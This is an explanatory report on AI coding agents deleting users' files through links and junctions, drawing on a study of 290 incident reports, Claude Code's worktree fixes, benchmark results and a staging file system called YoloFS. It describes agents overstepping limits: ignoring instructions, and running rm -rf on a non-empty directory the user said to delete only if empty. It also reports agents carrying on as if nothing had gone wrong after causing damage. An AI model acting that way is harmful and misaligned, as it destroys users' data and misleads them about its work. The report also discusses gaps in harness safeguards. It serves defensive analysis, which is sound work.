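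## What AI agents have deleted through links, and where the check was placed

Public reports describe two cases in which Claude Code followed a junction and deleted a user's files. Most other reported deletions by agents involved ordinary files and directories. The reports give some idea of how agents delete files through links and whether the model, the harness or the file system could have prevented it.

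### A study of 290 reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), written for the Symposium on Operating Systems Principles (SOSP), collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports came from GitHub issues (205), social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). The collection excludes duplicates and reports in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

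The researchers sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits that demonstrated an attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. They first read 100 reports by hand and defined the categories. An AI agent then labelled all of them. The researchers compared its labels with their own on those 100, reviewed the rest by hand and refined the definitions.

The figures on harm cover only the 207 incidents and exploits, and each figure leaves out reports where the answer is unknown:

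| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| The harm was a deletion | 39% | Incidents and exploits with a known type of operation |
| The user could not recover some or all of the data | 40% | Incidents and exploits where recoverability is known |
| The agent continued as if nothing had gone wrong | 68% | Incidents and exploits where the agent's reaction is known |

The first row amounts to at most about 80 deletions. The second covers overwritten files as well as deleted ones, so it doesn't show how often a deletion was permanent. The third suggests that an agent's claim of success is weak evidence that a link's target survived.

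These figures can't be converted to rates, because nobody knows how many agent sessions ended without harm. People are also more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a correct `rm`. The counts for each product depend on where its users complain, so Claude Code's 97 reports and Cursor's 37 don't show that Claude Code is more dangerous.

The study's full list describes each of its 290 reports in one line, and only one of those lines mentions a deletion through a link. Three others mention symbolic links but concern sandbox faults in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In a fifth, an agent copied empty iCloud placeholders, then deleted the originals with `rm -rf`, destroying 110 legal documents. These placeholders resemble the OneDrive placeholders that some programs mistake for links.

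The number of link cases may be higher. A one-line description can omit a link, and a user who loses files may never find out that a link was involved. The rule for leaving out requested deletions could also have excluded some cases, because a user who asks an agent to delete `project/data` has, in a sense, asked for a deletion. But a check for links would not have prevented most of the deletions in the list, which have other causes, such as a badly quoted path, as in *[Windows] Agent Shell*, or a command run in the wrong directory.

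### Two losses through junctions

The study's only link-related deletion is entry R98, which refers to issue 29249 in Claude Code's public bug tracker. According to Zhong and colleagues, Claude Code followed NTFS junctions while removing worktrees from a pnpm monorepo and permanently deleted folders in the user's Windows profile.

Agents often keep their edits separate by working in a Git worktree, which is an additional working copy of a repository in its own directory. The JavaScript package manager pnpm links packages into a project instead of copying them, and on Windows those links are junctions. A Windows worktree with packages installed by pnpm can therefore contain many junctions, even if the user has never created one.

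It's unclear from the entry how the junctions led to the profile, and whether the model ran a delete command or Claude Code's own cleanup code removed the worktrees. The second question matters for prevention because a careful model can change the commands it sends but not the code the harness runs by itself.

The other case, issue 36339, isn't in the study's list. *How to Stop Claude Code from Deleting Your Files* (yurukusa, 2026) describes it in two sentences. Claude Code, running on Windows through WSL, followed a project subdirectory that was a junction to the user's home directory and deleted the whole home directory. The page promotes yurukusa's own tool for blocking such commands, so it is weaker evidence than the issue itself would be.

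It doesn't give the command either. In WSL, `rm -rf` should remove only the junction unless the path ends in a slash or continues past the junction. If the description is accurate, the path probably had one of these forms, or another program did the deleting.

### The fix in Claude Code 2.1.205

Claude Code's own cleanup code had a bug of this kind. Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.205 list a fix for worktree removal on Windows, which had been deleting files outside the worktree if the worktree contained an NTFS junction or a directory symbolic link. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.205* (2026) dates the release to 8 July 2026.

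An earlier release had fixed a narrower problem. According to a repost of its notes, *github CometixSpace/claude-code v2.1.146*, removing a background job's worktree on Windows no longer followed junctions into the main repository. The entry doesn't mention other worktrees or symbolic links, so Claude Code may have had the same mistake in more than one removal routine.

Neither entry gives an issue number. The description of the July fix resembles issue 29249, but the notes don't show that Anthropic made the fix in response to that issue or that the fix covers what happened there.

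According to Anthropic's current documentation, removing a worktree on Windows doesn't delete files outside it. If a folder in the worktree is a junction or a directory symbolic link, Claude Code deletes only the link.

The bug was dangerous partly because Claude Code often removes worktrees without asking. When an unnamed interactive session ends, it checks the worktree for changed or untracked files, uncommitted work in submodules and new commits. If it finds none, it deletes the worktree and its branch. It also removes a subagent's worktree when the subagent finishes without changes, and it periodically removes old worktrees.

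Suppose Ana starts a session in a new worktree. Git doesn't track the dataset, so the worktree has no `data` directory, and she creates a junction named `data` that points to `D:\archive\data`. If the project's `.gitignore` lists `data`, the junction probably doesn't count as an untracked file. She only asks the agent questions about the code, so the worktree has no changes when she exits, and Claude Code removes the worktree without a confirmation prompt. With the bug, that removal could have deleted the 1,200 files in the archive, although Ana hadn't asked for a deletion and the model hadn't issued one.

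The promise in the documentation covers worktrees that Claude Code removes itself. If the model runs a recursive delete command through the shell, the result still depends on the command and the path it is given.

### Tasks that used symbolic links

Zhong and colleagues also gave agents 112 small tasks, each with one file operation, such as reading, copying or deleting. Each path stayed inside the project, led outside it, or went through a symbolic link. Going by the paper's description, 22 tasks used a link.

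An automated driver ran each agent in a terminal and approved its permission requests. It then compared the files with an expected result. One setup added YoloFS, a file system that the researchers built to hold an agent's changes for review.

| Setup | Model | Passed, 22 link tasks | Passed, all 112 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 98% |
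| Claude Code with YoloFS | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 99% |
| Copilot CLI | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 96% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 63% | 75% |

The percentages are based on only 22 tasks. Claude Code failed one of the link tasks, Copilot three and Gemini about eight. Claude Code and Copilot used the same model, so the difference of two tasks came from their harnesses or from chance.

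The results are limited evidence of how safely these agents delete links, because only three of the 22 link tasks were deletions and the paper doesn't report them separately. Two involved deleting a file, and the third deleting files that matched a pattern. The tasks for deleting a directory didn't use links, so none of the tasks appears to match the `project/data` case.

An agent can also fail a task without damaging anything. In most of Gemini's failures across the full set, its harness refused access to a path outside the project. A refused deletion counts as a failure but leaves the target intact.

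It is also unclear what a pass means for the three deletions. YoloFS's *Benchmark methodology and results* explains that the checker looks at whether files exist, what they contain and what permissions they have, but neither that page nor the paper specifies the expected result when an agent deletes a link. Codex's 100% is reassuring if a pass requires the link to be gone and the target to remain, but not if it requires the target to be gone. To use the score as evidence about links, a reader would have to look up the expected file state for those tasks in the benchmark itself.

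### Three places for the check

An agent can check for links by habit, the harness can include code that handles them, or the file system can hold every deletion until the user has reviewed it. Each catches different mistakes:

| Situation | The model's habit | Code in the harness | A file system that stages changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is about to run `rm -r project/data/` | Prevents the loss if the agent checks the path and uses plain `rm` without the slash | Prevents the loss if a sandbox makes the archive read-only | Keeps the archive's files until the user approves their deletion |
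| The harness removes a worktree that contains a junction | No effect, because the model doesn't run the removal | Prevents the loss if the code deletes only the link | No effect if the harness's cleanup runs outside the staged view |
| The user wants disk space back, but the agent removes only the link | Prevents the misunderstanding if the agent asks first | No effect | Shows the user that only the link is gone |

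In the study's analysis, the model was a contributing cause in 168 of the 290 reports and the harness in 218. Many reports had more than one cause.

### The model's own habit

An agent can follow the full procedure for removing a link in any harness, without special software. The model is also the only one of the three that can compare what is at the path with what the user meant.

But a habit of checking is unreliable. Zhong and colleagues attribute 56 reports to instructions that the model didn't follow. These fall into two overlapping groups: 38 in which the model ignored the instructions, and 28 in which the instructions had dropped out of its context, the text it can take into account, when the harness shortened a long session. An instruction to test for links before every deletion can be lost in the same way, and even a better model can't follow an instruction that is no longer in its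 context.

One report in the list is similar to the link problem. A user asked Claude Code to remove a directory only if it was empty. The directory was not empty, but Claude Code ran `rm -rf` on it and deleted files that had no other copy. `rmdir` would have failed and left the files in place, even if the model had not checked the directory first.

The study also tested whether agents investigate before they act, using 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as a build or a formatter, secretly deleted or overwrote files. In three of the tasks, the command was a single readable script in a project of at most 26 lines. Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini all failed those three, although reading the script first would have revealed the damage. Across all 11 tasks, Claude Code and Copilot each investigated and asked the user only once.

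### Code in the harness

The fix in Claude Code 2.1.205 shows the main advantage of this approach, which is that correct removal code handles links properly every time, even if the model doesn't check for them. But the fix covers only one operation, and agents do much of their work through the shell, where the harness runs programs that aren't part of its own code.

Claude Code runs some checks on shell commands in worktrees. For example, it refuses commands that run in the main checkout and some that direct Git there. But according to Anthropic's documentation, none of these checks tracks which files a command writes. If a worktree contains a link to the main checkout, a delete command that follows the link could presumably pass all the checks.

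Other checks look for dangerous deletions. Since version 2.1.205, Claude Code's auto mode, which approves many commands on its own, asks the user before running `rm -rf` on a variable whose value it can't work out. Anthropic says that "catastrophic removal commands" still cause a prompt even when permission prompts are turned off. Filters that check only a command's text are generally unreliable, because the text alone doesn't determine which files the command will affect.

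Approval prompts show the user a command, but `rm -r project/data/` looks the same whether it will delete a few temporary files or the whole archive. Zhong and colleagues found uninformative prompts in 31 reports. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, the harness approved the agent's actions automatically.

Harnesses can also check the path after resolving its links. Docker does this in its file tools for agents when a developer restricts them to certain directories, so a link inside an allowed directory can't lead them outside it. This check is right for reading and writing but wrong for removing a link. A delete tool that resolved `project/data` completely would refuse a harmless removal or, if the archive were also an allowed directory, might delete the target.

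A sandbox protects the target more directly. If it makes `/mnt/archive` read-only, a command that follows the link gets an error for every file it tries to delete. Of the six harnesses the study compared, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot leave the sandbox off until the user enables it. Codex and Cursor turn it on but may offer to run a blocked command without it, and OpenCode has no sandbox. Even an active sandbox doesn't protect a target inside a writable directory.

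Links can also break the sandbox. In the three Codex reports that mention symbolic links, the sandbox failed because the user's home directory, the temporary directory or Codex's settings directory was a link. When the home directory was a link, Codex fell back on asking for permission, so the user had to read the commands and decide.

### A file system that stages changes

Zhong and colleagues argue that neither the model nor the harness can reliably predict what a command will do to files, but the file system handles every change as it happens. Their file system, YoloFS, sits on top of the existing Linux file system and makes changes appear to the agent's commands to take effect normally.

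When a command deletes a file, YoloFS marks the path as missing in that view and adds a record to a journal, but the original stays on disk. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot, but it cannot commit changes to the real file system. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them.

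YoloFS also asks the user before a command gets access to a path that no rule covers. The request names the path and the operation, so it can reveal a link that the command conceals. If the agent ran `rm -r project/data/` in Ana's project, the sequence should be roughly this:

1. `rm` follows the link, and YoloFS asks Ana about access to a path under `/mnt/archive/data`. She can refuse, because she expected the agent to work only in the project.
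2. If she allows it, `rm` appears to delete the 1,200 files, but the archive on disk doesn't change.
3. YoloFS gives the agent a list of 1,200 deletions. The agent expected one, so it has good reason to return to the previous snapshot.
4. If the agent misses the problem, the deletions are still in the list that Ana reviews before committing.

Git can't provide the same protection, because it doesn't record files outside the repository and normally skips those listed in `.gitignore`. The archive is outside the project, so `git checkout` could not restore its files.

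The researchers reran the 11 tasks with hidden side effects using Claude Code with YoloFS, without adding an instruction to look for damage. In eight tasks, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In one of these, it saw that a code-checking tool had deleted two files, found this unusual and returned to the earlier snapshot. Without YoloFS, Claude Code had failed ten of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other one.

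In the remaining three tasks, the agent accepted the damage because it seemed to fit the request. In one, a deployment script copied the source directory and then deleted the original, and the agent took this for normal behaviour. YoloFS still held the changes for review, which is why the project's benchmark page gives the score as 11 out of 11. But no user reviewed the changes in these three tasks, so for them the score shows only that someone could have caught the damage.

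An ambiguous request about a link could end the same way. If Ana asks the agent to "delete the data folder" and it deletes the archive's files, 1,200 deletions may look like what she wanted unless she notices in the review that the files were in `/mnt/archive`. A user who approves every prompt without reading it may also approve the final list unread, and committing the changes actually deletes the files.

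The people who built YoloFS also designed its tests, and none of the 11 tasks is described as involving a link. YoloFS receives the commands that the agent runs, so it would probably not stage a worktree removal by the harness's own code. It supports Linux kernel versions 6.8 and 7.0 but doesn't run on Windows, so it could not have protected the Windows profile in issue 29249.
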